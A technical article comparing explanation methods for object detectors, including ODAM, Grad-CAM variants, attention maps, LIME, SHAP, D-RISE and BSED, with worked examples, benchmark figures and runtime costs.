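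In this architecture, the map's brightness follows the raw scores, so a dim map mostly repeats the low confidence printed beside the box. Scaling per detection is still better for seeing where a weak score came from. The other two scales are for comparing detections. A reader who doesn't know which scale the software used can't tell from the map whether an error had high or low confidence.

### ODAM: keeping the gradient at each location

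ODAM, short for object detector activation maps, is Zhao and Chan's method for explaining one box at a time. It gives every cell of every channel its own weight:

heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ Φ(gₖ) ∘ Aₖ )

Here gₖ is the gradient of the target with respect to feature map Aₖ, ∘ means cell-by-cell multiplication, and Φ is a local smoothing step. Without Φ, the formula is HiResCAM with the negative values set to zero. The gradients are noisy from one cell to the next, so Zhao and Chan smooth them with a Gaussian kernel, which blends each gradient with its neighbours. They adapt the kernel's size to the size of the predicted object.

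ODAM separates the dogs because, as the table above shows, cells around the right-hand dog have almost no gradient for the left-hand box, so they stay dark however active their channels are. Zhao and Chan combine a detection's class map and four coordinate maps into one overall map by keeping the highest value at each location.

Like HiResCAM, ODAM is not guaranteed to be exact on most detectors, so its quality has to be tested by experiment. Zhao and Chan tested it on COCO photographs with an FCOS detector, taking the feature maps from the feature pyramid. They compared it with Grad-CAM and with the masking method D-RISE, which used 5,000 masks per image. All figures are percentages or areas on a scale of 0 to 100.

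| | Grad-CAM | D-RISE | ODAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 26.7 | 82.6 | 91.9 |
| Energy-based pointing game (higher is better) | 20.7 | 17.4 | 73.1 |
| Leakage onto other objects (lower is better) | 77.0 | 71.0 | 34.8 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 92.79 | 73.35 | 72.68 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 36.78 | 43.35 | 50.33 |

Grad-CAM does badly on every measure. Its deletion area of 92.79 means the detector's confidence hardly fell until most of the image was gone, because many of the pixels removed first belonged to other objects. ODAM beats D-RISE by a large margin on location, by about seven points on insertion and by less than one point on deletion, so the claim that ODAM is also more faithful depends on the insertion score.

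Zhao and Chan call their leakage measure the object discrimination index. It is the share of the heatmap's total value on objects that falls inside the boxes of objects other than the one detected. If 60 units fall on the detected dog and 40 on another dog, the leakage is 40%. Overlapping boxes inflate it, since a pixel on the detected person may also lie inside a neighbour's box. When object outlines replaced the boxes, ODAM's leakage fell from 34.8% to 19.5%, while Grad-CAM's fell only from 77.0% to 72.7%.

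Confining a map to one detection is harder in crowds. On CrowdHuman, a set of photographs with about 23 people each, ODAM's leakage was 56.9%, against 91.4% for Grad-CAM and 95.3% for D-RISE. Zhao and Chan attribute the D-RISE result to the dataset's single class. D-RISE compares detections partly by their class probabilities, which do little to distinguish them when every object is a person.

The same heatmaps can help remove duplicate boxes. Zhao and Chan retrained the detector to produce similar maps for boxes on the same object and different maps for boxes on different objects. They then changed non-maximum suppression to keep a box that overlaps heavily with another if the correlation between their heatmaps is 0.2 or less, and to discard a box with little overlap if the correlation is above 0.8. On CrowdHuman, the average precision of FCOS rose from 87.8% to 89.3%, and that of Faster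 R-CNN from 86.9% to 88.1%. The gains are small, but they would not be possible if all the people in a picture had the same map. However, Zhao and Chan note that a map that separates objects cleanly leaves out context that the detector may have used.

The explanation tests on COCO covered only detections whose IoU with the annotated box exceeded 0.9. The scores therefore do not cover badly placed boxes and false alarms, which a reviewer would most want explained.

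### Adding the location as a second factor

Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM, from 2022, keeps Grad-CAM's averaged weights and multiplies the result by a second map that shows where the gradient was large. Yamauchi (2024), in *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++*, gives the formula as

heatmap(i,j) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i,j) · Sₖ(i,j) ), with Sₖ(i,j) = |gₖ(i,j)| / max |gₖ|

The space map Sₖ has values from 0 to 1. They are close to 0 around the other dog, which removes it from the heatmap, as also happens with ODAM.

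Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM and ODAM differ where gradients are negative. Suppose a channel has the value 4 in two cells of a four-cell grid and zero in the others. The gradient is 1 in the first active cell, −0.5 in the second and zero elsewhere. The average gradient is then 0.125, and the space map is 1 in the first cell and 0.5 in the second. Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM therefore gives 0.5 and 0.25, while ODAM without smoothing gives 4 and 0. The second cell lowered the score, but Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM shows it as moderately important because the space map ignores the gradient's sign.

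Yamauchi's newer version, Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++, replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. He says the older version marks only part of the evidence, such as a small area near the nose of a teddy bear, while the new one also covers the eyes and ears. He derives the coefficients much as Chattopadhyay and colleagues did for Grad-CAM++, but adds a mask that limits the calculation to the region from which the detector computed the score. Lerma and Lucas found that most of Grad-CAM++'s advantage on classifiers came from dropping the negative gradients, and the same may be true here.

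ODAM did less well in his tests. On Faster R-CNN, with the class probability as the tracked score, the insertion area was 0.942 for the new method, 0.916 for the old one and 0.745 for ODAM. Grad-CAM++, which highlights whole classes, also beat ODAM on insertion, with 0.853, and on deletion, but its peak fell on the right object only 65% of the time, against 92% for ODAM. Grad-CAM++ may score higher on insertion because a broad map restores more of the object and its surroundings early in the test. ODAM's lead over class-wide maps on FCOS did not carry over to this detector and protocol.

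Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM can highlight only the object even when the model has used the area around it, which Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad list as a strength. Leaving out that area improves location accuracy but makes the explanation less faithful to the model.

The same concern applies more strongly to G-CAME (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). They tested it mainly on YOLOX, a one-stage detector, using the last convolutional layer before the class scores. As in Tiny YOLOv3, the gradient of a box's score in that layer is non-zero in only one cell. G-CAME builds a Grad-CAM map and multiplies it by a Gaussian mask centred on this cell, so the map keeps its values near the centre of the detection and fades to zero further out.

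The width of the mask depends on the channel's average gradient and on how much the layer shrinks the image. The width formula does not use the size of the predicted box. To combine channels, Nguyen and colleagues separate those with positive weights from those with negative weights and then, oddly, subtract the negative part. Since that part is already negative, the combination formula as printed makes the map brighter where there is evidence against the class.

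In a two-stage detector, many cells have a nonzero gradient, so the gradient does not identify a single cell. For Faster R-CNN, *Efficient and Concise Explanations for Object Detection with Gaussian-Class Activation Mapping Explainer* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) centres the mask on the cell with the highest gradient, on the assumption that the relevant features lie around it.

G-CAME's maps depend on what the network has learned, because they changed when the method's developers replaced trained weights in YOLOX with random ones. But the mask, not the detector's use of the image, determines how far from the centre a map can reach. This partly explains G-CAME's high location scores.

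### Eigen-CAM: one map for every box

Eigen-CAM has no target score, so it produces only one map per image, even when the detector returns twenty boxes. Software can crop this map to each box, set everything outside to zero and stretch the values inside to run from 0 to 1, which makes the one map look like twenty explanations. Suppose the original values range from 2 to 10 in the left-hand dog's box and from 1 to 3 in the right-hand dog's. After stretching, each box has an equally bright peak and a dark surround. A box drawn by hand on an empty patch of lawn, where the values range from 0.1 to 0.4, would get the same bright peak, although the detector found nothing there.

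Stretching the values in a cropped map does not change which pixels are brighter than others. Where the boxes of two people overlap, a pixel that is brighter than its neighbour in one person's map is also brighter in the other's, so the maps can't show which features the detector assigned to each person. Cropping also removes any evidence that the detector used context outside the box. If such maps are scored with the energy-based pointing game against the predicted box, every detection gets 100%, including the wrong ones.

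An uncropped Eigen-CAM map is a reasonable way to see what a layer responds to overall, but displaying it as if it explained each box separately is misleading.

### Which layer to read

All of these methods compute the map from a chosen layer's activations, and the choice of layer can change the map as much as the choice of method. Selvaraju and colleagues recommended the last convolutional layers of a classifier as the best compromise between semantic information and spatial detail. A detector has no single equivalent because it has several pyramid levels and a head with its own layers.

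The map must be computed at the feature pyramid level that produced the box. In a one-stage detector, each candidate box comes from one level. The head's inputs at other levels do not affect the box's score, so their gradients are zero and ODAM or Grad-CAM would produce a blank map there. Eigen-CAM does not use gradients, so it would produce a map at any level, and the map would not reveal that the level was wrong.

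Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026) show in *PIEDet* how strictly detectors divide objects among levels. They ran YOLOv8 on ExDark, a set of low-light photographs, using one level at a time. The figures are mean average precision, in percent.

| Level used | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells 8 pixels apart | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Cells 16 pixels apart | 0.0 | 14.9 | 7.6 |
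| Cells 32 pixels apart | 0.0 | 4.9 | 29.0 |

A map for a large object usually has to come from the coarsest grid, where each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. This grid blurs the map's outline, so the blur does not mean that the detector picked up the object poorly.

The map also depends on the depth of the layer. Directly below the scores, the gradient may be nonzero in only one cell, as in YOLOX. In earlier layers, more cells feed into the same score, so the map spreads over the object and its surroundings, but more nonlinear layers separate it from the score it is meant to explain. ODAM uses the feature pyramid, which is a compromise between the two.

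In a two-stage detector, the heatmap can leave out context entirely, depending on the layer used to compute it. Faster R-CNN computes a class score from the features inside a proposal, so at the layer that feeds this step, the gradient is zero everywhere outside the proposal. At that layer, ODAM can't highlight the road beside a car, except where smoothing spreads the heatmap past the proposal's edge. The road can still influence the score because each cell inside the proposal responds to a much larger patch of the image, so an empty background in the heatmap isn't evidence that the detector ignored the background.

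The choice of layer also complicates comparisons between detectors. Hung and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Comparative Study of YOLOv8 to YOLOv11 Performance in Underwater Vision Tasks*, used Grad-CAM on four generations of YOLO and had to set the layers by hand for each one because the architectures differ. If two versions produce different heatmaps of the same fish, the cause may be the choice of layer rather than what the models learned.

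### Reading the attention of a transformer detector

DETR (detection transformer), which gave its name to a newer family of detectors, starts with a fixed set of object queries. Each query is a learned vector that collects information from the image and produces at most one detection. Each query therefore belongs to one candidate box from the start, without anchors or non-maximum suppression.

A query collects information through cross-attention. In the basic version, the weights that query qᵢ gives to the locations of the image are

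aᵢ = softmax( qᵢ Kᵀ / √d )

where K holds one vector for each location and d is the length of the vectors. The weights add up to 1, and arranged as a grid they form a heatmap. Xiang, Li and Dai (2026), in *EIVE*, use these weights as the explanation of the box, with no gradients and no masking.

EIVE first finds the query that best matches the detection, scoring each query by its probability for the class times the IoU of its box with the target box. It then combines that query's attention maps from all six decoder layers, which successively update the queries with information from the image. EIVE computes both a weighted average of the maps, which keeps locations that were important in any layer, and a geometric mean, which keeps only locations that were important in all of them. The final map is the square root of the product of the two. For example, with two equally weighted layers, a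 location with attention 0.4 in both keeps the value 0.4, while a location with 0.79 in one layer and 0.01 in the other ends up at 0.19, despite having the same average.

On COCO, EIVE beat ODAM in the pointing game on four of five transformer detectors. On Deformable DETR, which samples a few points at several scales instead of attending to every location, EIVE scored 99.6% and ODAM 75.1%. ODAM did better only on DINO, the most accurate of the five, where it scored 81.9% and EIVE 72.6%. EIVE also had better insertion scores on all five detectors, but the deletion scores were close on most. Xiang and colleagues applied the gradient-based methods to the last stage of the backbone, and ODAM might have done better with another layer.

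Much of EIVE's location accuracy comes from how it combines the layers. On Deformable DETR, a plain average of the six maps put 74.5% of the heatmap inside the object's box, while the full formula put 91.6% there using the same detector and attention. The formula suppresses scattered attention to the surroundings, which may remove context that the detector used. Xiang and colleagues report only location scores for this comparison, so it is unclear whether the full formula also makes the map more faithful.

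A more basic objection to attention maps is that the weights show where a query collected information, but not what the information was or whether it raised the score. Earlier transformer layers have also mixed information between locations, so the vector at the dog may already contain something about the lawn. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that attention alone often fails to reflect the basis of a classifier's decision.

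The maps can still suggest reasons for mistakes. In several photographs, DETR labelled a person as a bed, and the query's attention was spread over pillows, a quilt or wooden boards as well as the person. When the label was right, the attention was mostly on the body. For these examples, Xiang and colleagues used the last layer's attention alone, without the step that suppresses scattered attention.

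### PIEDet: building the explanation into the detector

PIEDet goes further and makes the heatmap part of how the detector classifies. It is a one-stage detector with three pyramid levels, and at each level it learns one vector per class, called a prototype, plus one for the background. The score for class k in a cell is

score = σ( z · pₖ + bₖ )

where z is the cell's feature vector, pₖ is the normalised prototype, bₖ is a constant and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. To explain "dog", PIEDet takes the "dog" scores of all cells, enlarges the grids of the three levels to the size of the image and averages them.

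The detector itself uses these scores, so no separate method has to estimate them afterwards. The calculation has almost the same form as the 1 × 1 convolution in Tiny YOLOv3, where Grad-CAM also shows a grid of class scores. PIEDet differs mainly in its training. Xiang and colleagues trained it to push the prototypes of different classes apart, and to match cells inside an annotated object to the prototype of its class and all other cells to the background. Each pyramid level is trained only on objects of a suitable size. This training is part of the reason the maps fall on objects.

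PIEDet was also more accurate than YOLOv8. Its mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5 was 69.1% on ExDark, compared with 64.4% for YOLOv8, and it was also higher on two sets of foggy images. PIEDet's maps explained detections about as well as ODAM's. Its class insertion scores were better than ODAM's on both foggy sets but worse on ExDark, and its class deletion scores were worse on all three datasets.

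Because PIEDet's maps are for classes rather than single detections, Xiang and colleagues adapted their tests to use one map for all the detections of a class in an image. For the photograph of two dogs, PIEDet produces one "dog" map covering both, so a reviewer who doubts one of the boxes would still need a method such as ODAM. PIEDet also has to be trained from the start, so it can't explain a detector that is already in use.

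## How LIME and SHAP explain a detection by masking the image

Masking methods such as LIME and SHAP don't require a choice of layer, but their results depend on how they divide the image, what they replace the hidden parts with and how they find the original box in each new list of detections.

### The LIME algorithm

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates a model's behaviour around one image with a linear formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for classifiers. The image version works as follows, with the default settings that Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe:

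1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The default algorithm for this is Quickshift. A photograph may have anywhere from about ten to a hundred superpixels.
2. Make 1,000 masked copies of the image. For each copy, flip a coin for every superpixel to decide whether it stays visible, and fill the hidden ones with their own mean colour.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the target score.
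4. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more superpixels are visible.
5. Fit a linear formula to the scores by weighted least squares.

The formula has the form

score ≈ β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …

where zⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. If v is the visible share of the superpixels, the weight of a copy is

π = exp( −(1 − √v)² / (2 × 0.25²) )

With its default settings, LIME gives the original image a weight of 1, a copy with half the superpixels visible a weight of 0.50, and a copy with a quarter visible a weight of 0.14.

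The coefficient βⱼ is the importance of superpixel j. A coefficient of 0.3 means that, in the linear approximation, the score is 0.3 higher when the superpixel is visible. A negative coefficient means that showing the superpixel lowers the score, so it counts as evidence against the detection. A Grad-CAM map sets such areas to zero, but LIME can display them in a second colour. By default, the LIME software highlights only the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

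Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out two limits of this approach. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch is responsible for the label, so hiding patches can't explain it. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the original image, a linear formula may not be able to describe it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits the masked copies and reporting this to the user.

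### Finding the same box in a masked image

To explain a detection, LIME needs a rule that matches the original detection to a box the detector predicts in each masked copy of the image and turns the match into a score.

In *Surrogate Object Detection Explainer (SODEx) with YOLOv4 and LIME* (2021), SODEx keeps the new boxes that have the same class as the original box and an IoU with it above 0.4. It returns the class score of the one with the highest IoU, or 0 if no box qualifies. In YOLOv4, the class score is the objectness multiplied by the class probability. LIME can then treat the detector as a classifier for whether this particular object is in the image.

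The SODEx paper applied this to a version of YOLOv4 retrained to find people. In the 200 highest-scoring detections, the green (positive) superpixels were mostly on the person, typically on the arms and legs, and red superpixels were often close by. In one photograph, a second person standing behind the first lowered the score. Context such as a bicycle was expected to raise the score for a person, but the paper found no sign of this. The test was unlikely to show such an effect because it included only images with a person who filled between a third and two thirds of the frame, and a detector hardly needs context to find people that large.

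SODEx explains the confidence in the label and largely ignores the position of the box. Suppose that hiding the dog's legs makes the box shrink until its IoU with the original is 0.45, while the class score stays at 0.8. SODEx still records 0.8, but it would record 0 if the IoU dropped to 0.39.

D-RISE includes the position in the score. Petsiuk and colleagues define the similarity between the target detection t and a new candidate j as

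s(t, j) = IoU(t, j) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ

where P is the vector of class probabilities, cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors and O is the objectness score. For detectors without an objectness score, they leave out the last factor. The score of a masked image is the highest similarity that any candidate reaches. For example, let the target be "dog" with a probability of 1, and let the best candidate have an IoU of 0.8, an objectness of 0.9 and probabilities of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". The cosine is 0.6 / √(0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.89, and the similarity is 0.8 × 0.89 × 0.9 = 0.64. Because the three factors are multiplied, a candidate with a low value on any of them gets a low score. The shrunken box with an IoU of 0.45 could score at most 0.45.

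The cosine depends only on the proportions of the class probabilities. If "dog" fell from 0.6 to 0.06 and "cat" from 0.3 to 0.03, the cosine would stay at 0.89 even though the detector had lost most of its confidence. BSED, a later method, instead multiplies the IoU by the probability of the target class. *Det-LIME* (Zhou, Johnston and Bent, 2026) also combines overlap with confidence, but caps the confidence at 0.95.

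D-RISE also differs from LIME in its masks, which it makes from a 16 × 16 grid instead of superpixels. It keeps each cell with a probability of 0.5, enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and crops it at a random offset. On a 1000 × 600 photograph, each cell covers about 62 × 37 pixels, and the random offsets vary where the cell borders fall. The heatmap is the sum of 5,000 masks, each multiplied by the score of its masked image, so areas that were visible when the score was high get high values.

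One set of masked images is enough to explain every detection in the photograph, since each original box can be matched against the same lists. Petsiuk and colleagues also explain objects that the detector missed, using a box and a label supplied by a person. Gradient methods can't do this because they have no output to start from.

### A dog made of two superpixels

The methods are easiest to compare on an example small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a dog consists of two superpixels, its head and its body, and the matching rule gives these scores:

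| Visible | Score | LIME's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Head and body | 0.9 | 1 |
| Head | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Body | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.0003 |

With neither visible, the detector loses the box, so the score is 0.

If we first ignore the weights, the least-squares coefficient of the head is the average score with the head visible minus the average with it hidden: (0.9 + 0.8)/2 − (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.65. For the body, it is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 − (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.25. The constant β₀ is 0.075.

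The fit misses all four scores by 0.075. For the whole dog, it predicts 0.975, where the detector gave 0.9. In a linear formula, the body adds the same amount whether or not the head is visible, but in the detector's scores it adds 0.4 without the head and only 0.1 with it, because the two parts are partly interchangeable as evidence.

In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) found the same pattern in a real classifier. For a photograph labelled "Eskimo dog", LIME gave the two most important superpixels coefficients of about 0.4 and 0.3. The first alone produced a probability of 77%, and adding the second raised it only to 81%. They propose replacing the linear formula with a small decision tree, which can represent such interactions.

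LIME's weights change the answer for the two-part dog. The image with neither part visible has almost no weight, so the formula can fit the other three scores nearly perfectly. The head's coefficient becomes 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.50 and the body's becomes 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.10. These are the drops in the score when one part is hidden from the full picture, whereas 0.65 and 0.25 are averages over all the combinations. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who sees 0.10 for the body might conclude that the detector could barely use it, even though the body alone is enough for a score of 0.4.

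D-RISE would give the head 0.85 and the body 0.65, up to a constant factor, since these are the average scores when each part is visible. A patch of lawn with no effect would get 0.525, the average over all masks, so D-RISE values only show which areas matter more than others. Subtracting 0.525 from each value and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.65 for the head, 0.25 for the body and 0 for the lawn, the same as the unweighted fit.

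### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values, which LIFT-CAM approximates for channels, can also measure the importance of image regions. If the regions are revealed one at a time, each gets credit for the change in the score when it appears. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

The dog's head and body can come in two orders. If the head comes first, it gets 0.8 and the body gets 0.1. If the body comes first, it gets 0.4 and the head gets 0.5. The averages are 0.65 for the head and 0.25 for the body, as in the unweighted fit, and they add up to the full score of 0.9.

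For M regions, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of regions that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of regions in it, and f(S) is the score with only those regions visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S appear before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, as LIME's do, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency together. Local accuracy means that the numbers and a constant add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes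 at least as much as before in every combination of features, its number does not go down.

They also showed that a weighted linear fit can produce Shapley values. This method, KernelSHAP, follows the same steps as LIME but gives a masked image with k of M regions visible the weight

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions out of M. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty image, which forces the formula to match both scores exactly. In the example of the dog, this sets β₀ to 0 and makes the coefficients add up to 0.9. The two remaining images have equal weights, and the best fit is again 0.65 and 0.25.

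KernelSHAP gives the highest weights to masked images with nearly all regions visible or nearly all hidden. With ten regions, an image with one region visible or one region hidden has 70 times the weight of an image with five visible. LIME instead gives an image less weight the more regions are hidden. Lundberg and Lee criticise this weighting as a heuristic choice that violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

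### Why LIME and SHAP drift apart with more regions

With two regions, LIME differs from SHAP only because of LIME's weights. With more regions, the results differ even if the fit is unweighted. Suppose a bicycle consists of four superpixels, and the detector gives it a score of 1 if all four are visible and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each superpixel's Shapley value is 1/4. In an unweighted fit, each superpixel gets a coefficient of 1/8, because it changes the score only when the other three are visible, which happens in one out of eight masked images if each superpixel is masked with probability 1/2.

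Garreau and Mardaoui proved a general version of this for simple shape detectors and confirmed it by running LIME on images of handwritten digits. If the shape extends over p superpixels, LIME gives each one a weight of about 1/2^(p−1), while the Shapley value would be 1/p. For a shape split into ten superpixels, the LIME weight is about 0.002, which sampling noise could easily hide, and the Shapley value is 0.1.

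LIME and SHAP give different results because they choose masks differently. LIME decides whether to hide each superpixel by a coin flip, so almost every mask hides about half of the image. With 100 superpixels, about 96% of the masks leave between 40 and 60 visible. LIME's weights for these masks range only from 0.34 to 0.67, so they barely change the result. Shapley values weight every stage of revealing the image equally, from nearly empty to nearly complete. An object that the detector recognises only when most of it is visible therefore shows up much more clearly with SHAP.

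### The cost of exact Shapley values, and BSED

An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of visible regions, which takes 2^M runs of the detector for M regions. That is 1,024 runs for ten regions, about a million for 20 and more than a quadrillion for 50. *Verified SHAP* (2026) obtained exact values for 64 superpixels on a small classifier of handwritten digits without scoring every combination, by proving that the score was constant over many of them. The proof requires access to the network, so the method can't be used on a detector that can only be queried.

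KernelSHAP samples the combinations instead. The version in the RAPIDS software library, which is for tabular data, defaults to 2M + 2,048 runs for M features, which would be 2,148 runs for 50 image regions. The values are estimates, and more samples reduce their variance.

Shapley estimates have been used on detectors since at least 2018, when Explain to Fix applied them to detection failures, according to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026). *BSED* (Kuroki and Yamasaki) estimates Shapley values using random masks like those of D-RISE. It divides the image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels and replaces hidden patches with black. An image 600 pixels square has about 360 patches, which is too many to compute exact Shapley values.

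BSED groups the masks into layers by the share of the image that stays visible. The standard four layers show 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image. BSED runs the detector on 6,000 masked images per layer, or 24,000 in total, and estimates for each layer how much higher the score is when a given patch is visible than when it is hidden. A patch's value is the average of these estimates over the layers, which approximates how the Shapley formula weights all stages equally.

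On the four-part bicycle, a part makes a difference only if the other three are visible. The probability of this is 0.2³ = 0.008 in the sparsest layer and 0.8³ = 0.512 in the fullest. The average over the four layers is 0.2, which is closer to the exact value of 0.25 than the 0.125 from a single layer at 50%. Kuroki and Yamasaki measured a similar improvement on COCO photographs, where the average gap between the sum of a map's values and the score they should add up to was 0.51 with one layer, 0.30 with two and 0.18 with four. BSED is therefore closer to the Shapley value than a method that always hides half the image, but its values still don't add up exactly.

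Unlike D-RISE maps, BSED maps have a natural zero and can show negative contributions. YOLOv5s, a small detector, labelled a dog as a horse. Kuroki and Yamasaki computed a map for the correct label, "dog", and hid the pixels with the most negative values. After they hid only a few, the label changed to "dog". In another photograph, hiding parts of the background made the detector find a person it had missed. These tests confirm that the negative areas lowered the score. They don't show what the detector mistook those areas for, and black patches may affect a detector regardless of what they cover.

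### Settings that change the result

The same masking method can produce different heatmaps for the same detection. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes LIME as one possible combination of interchangeable parts, each of which affects the explanation.

LIME can't show any detail smaller than a superpixel. If one superpixel covers a dog's paw and the grass around it, both get the same value. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that automatic segmentation often fails when one object partly covers another, when the image is noisy or when the object has a strong pattern, such as a zebra's stripes. It lets the user draw the superpixels instead. Smaller superpixels aren't always better, because they divide an object into more pieces and can reduce the coefficient of each piece to almost zero, as with the bicycle.

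In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared segmentation algorithms on a classifier that recognised malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 infected cells, they measured the overlap, as IoU, between LIME's top superpixel and the area that people had marked as relevant. The average was 0.52 with default Quickshift and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed. They had tuned Compact-Watershed for this measure, so the fairer comparison is with tuned Quickshift, which reached 0.89. The classifier was the same throughout, and the overlap measures location accuracy, not faithfulness.

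Other methods mask different units. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) applies KernelSHAP to shapes found in the image, which may be nested. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) hides whole objects. This would help show whether a dog's lead affects the detection of the dog, but not whether the dog's head matters more than its body.

The colour used to fill hidden regions affects masking methods as well as deletion and insertion tests. When Sokol and Flach hid everything except the most important superpixel, the classifier's probability for "Eskimo dog" was 77% with mean colours and 9% with black. With the same masks, the top two superpixels also swapped places, with coefficients of 0.41 and 0.33 for mean colours and 0.30 and 0.33 for black.

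Filling a region with its mean colour doesn't hide it if the region is already uniform. A patch of lawn, for example, still looks like lawn. Garreau and Mardaoui's analysis likewise shows that the coefficient can be close to zero for a region that is important to the model if the fill resembles the original. A reviewer checking whether a detector relies on the grass around a dog could therefore wrongly conclude that it doesn't. A black fill removes the grass but adds dark shapes with sharp edges that the detector may never have seen in training. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes LIME-G, which fills the gaps with realistic content from an image generator, but the score then also depends on what the generator produces.

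**Visible share and kernel width.** Kuroki and Yamasaki showed that D-RISE maps can change noticeably with the share of the image that stays visible. If the detector can't find a small or faint object when half the image is hidden, nearly all the object's scores are close to zero and provide little information for the map. In LIME, the kernel width, 0.25 in the weight formula, determines how quickly the weights fall. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the LIME software, has a default width of 25, which makes all the weights practically equal. That width would give the dog's head and body 0.65 and 0.25, while LIME's own default gives 0.50 and 0.10. The difference is much smaller with many superpixels.

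The coefficients vary with the random seed because the masks are random. Suppose the scores scatter around the linear formula with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 1,000 masked images, each coefficient then has a standard error of about 0.02, so two superpixels with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.04 could easily swap ranks in the next run. Four times as many images would halve the error. Finer regions also need more masks to limit this noise. When Petsiuk and colleagues used a 30 × 30 grid instead of 16 × 16, their maps had more speckles.

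Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of masked images grows, but their guarantee requires far more images than anyone runs, because the required number rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels. Fixing the random seed, which determines the masks the software draws, makes the result reproducible. Sokol and Flach call this an illusion of stability, because a different seed could still give a different ranking. Running the method with several seeds and comparing the heatmaps shows which differences between regions are larger than the random variation, but each repetition needs another full set of detector runs.

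## The time each method needs in a real-time system

A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds (ms) to process each frame. If the detector needs 10 ms per image, LIME's default of 1,000 masked images takes 10 seconds, during which the camera records another 300 frames. D-RISE, with 5,000 masks, would take 50 seconds, and BSED, with 24,000, would take four minutes. The assumed 10 ms is realistic because Xiang and colleagues measured 133 frames a second for YOLOv8, or about 7.5 ms per image, on a server with RTX 3090 graphics processors (GPUs).

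### How the cost grows with the number of boxes

LIME can use one set of masked images for all the boxes in a frame, so explaining 20 boxes takes hardly longer than explaining one. Software that runs LIME separately for each box needs 200 seconds instead of 10 to explain all 20.

Gradient methods such as Grad-CAM and ODAM need a separate backward pass for each box. At 2 ms per pass, 20 boxes take 40 ms, which exceeds the time available for a frame. If the detector takes 10 ms to run, there is time left for only 11 boxes. Still, a frame would have to contain 5,000 boxes for the gradient maps to take as long as 1,000 masked detector runs shared by all boxes.

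Eigen-CAM needs one matrix decomposition per image, however many boxes there are, and the software has to compute only the first component. PIEDet needs no extra pass.

### Measured times

Activation methods are faster in all the published timings, but by very different margins. Zhao and Chan timed ODAM and D-RISE on the same detector. For the ODExAI benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues timed G-CAME, D-RISE and D-CLOSE, a masking method that uses superpixels of several sizes. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) compared D-RISE and KernelSHAP with their own method, HSIC, which needs fewer masks. In *Seeing through the Eyes of AI*, Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues (2026) ran LayerCAM on live images from an augmented-reality headset.

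| Method | Detector | GPU | Masks | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | FCOS | RTX 3090 | none | about 2 ms per box | Zhao and Chan |
| D-RISE | FCOS | RTX 3090 | 5,000 | about 3 minutes | Zhao and Chan |
| G-CAME | YOLOX, Faster R-CNN | Tesla T4 | none | 0.43–0.63 s | Nguyen and colleagues |
| D-CLOSE | YOLOX, Faster R-CNN | Tesla T4 | 2,000 | 70–73 s | Nguyen and colleagues |
| D-RISE | YOLOX, Faster R-CNN | Tesla T4 | 2,000 | 99–100 s | Nguyen and colleagues |
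| HSIC | YOLOv4 | RTX 3080 | 764 | 34 s | Novello and colleagues |
| D-RISE | YOLOv4 | RTX 3080 | 5,000 | 155 s | Novello and colleagues |
| KernelSHAP | YOLOv4 | RTX 3080 | 5,000 | 192 s | Novello and colleagues |
| LayerCAM | YOLOv8, YOLOv12 | desktop computer | none | about 0.25 s | Stanescu and colleagues |

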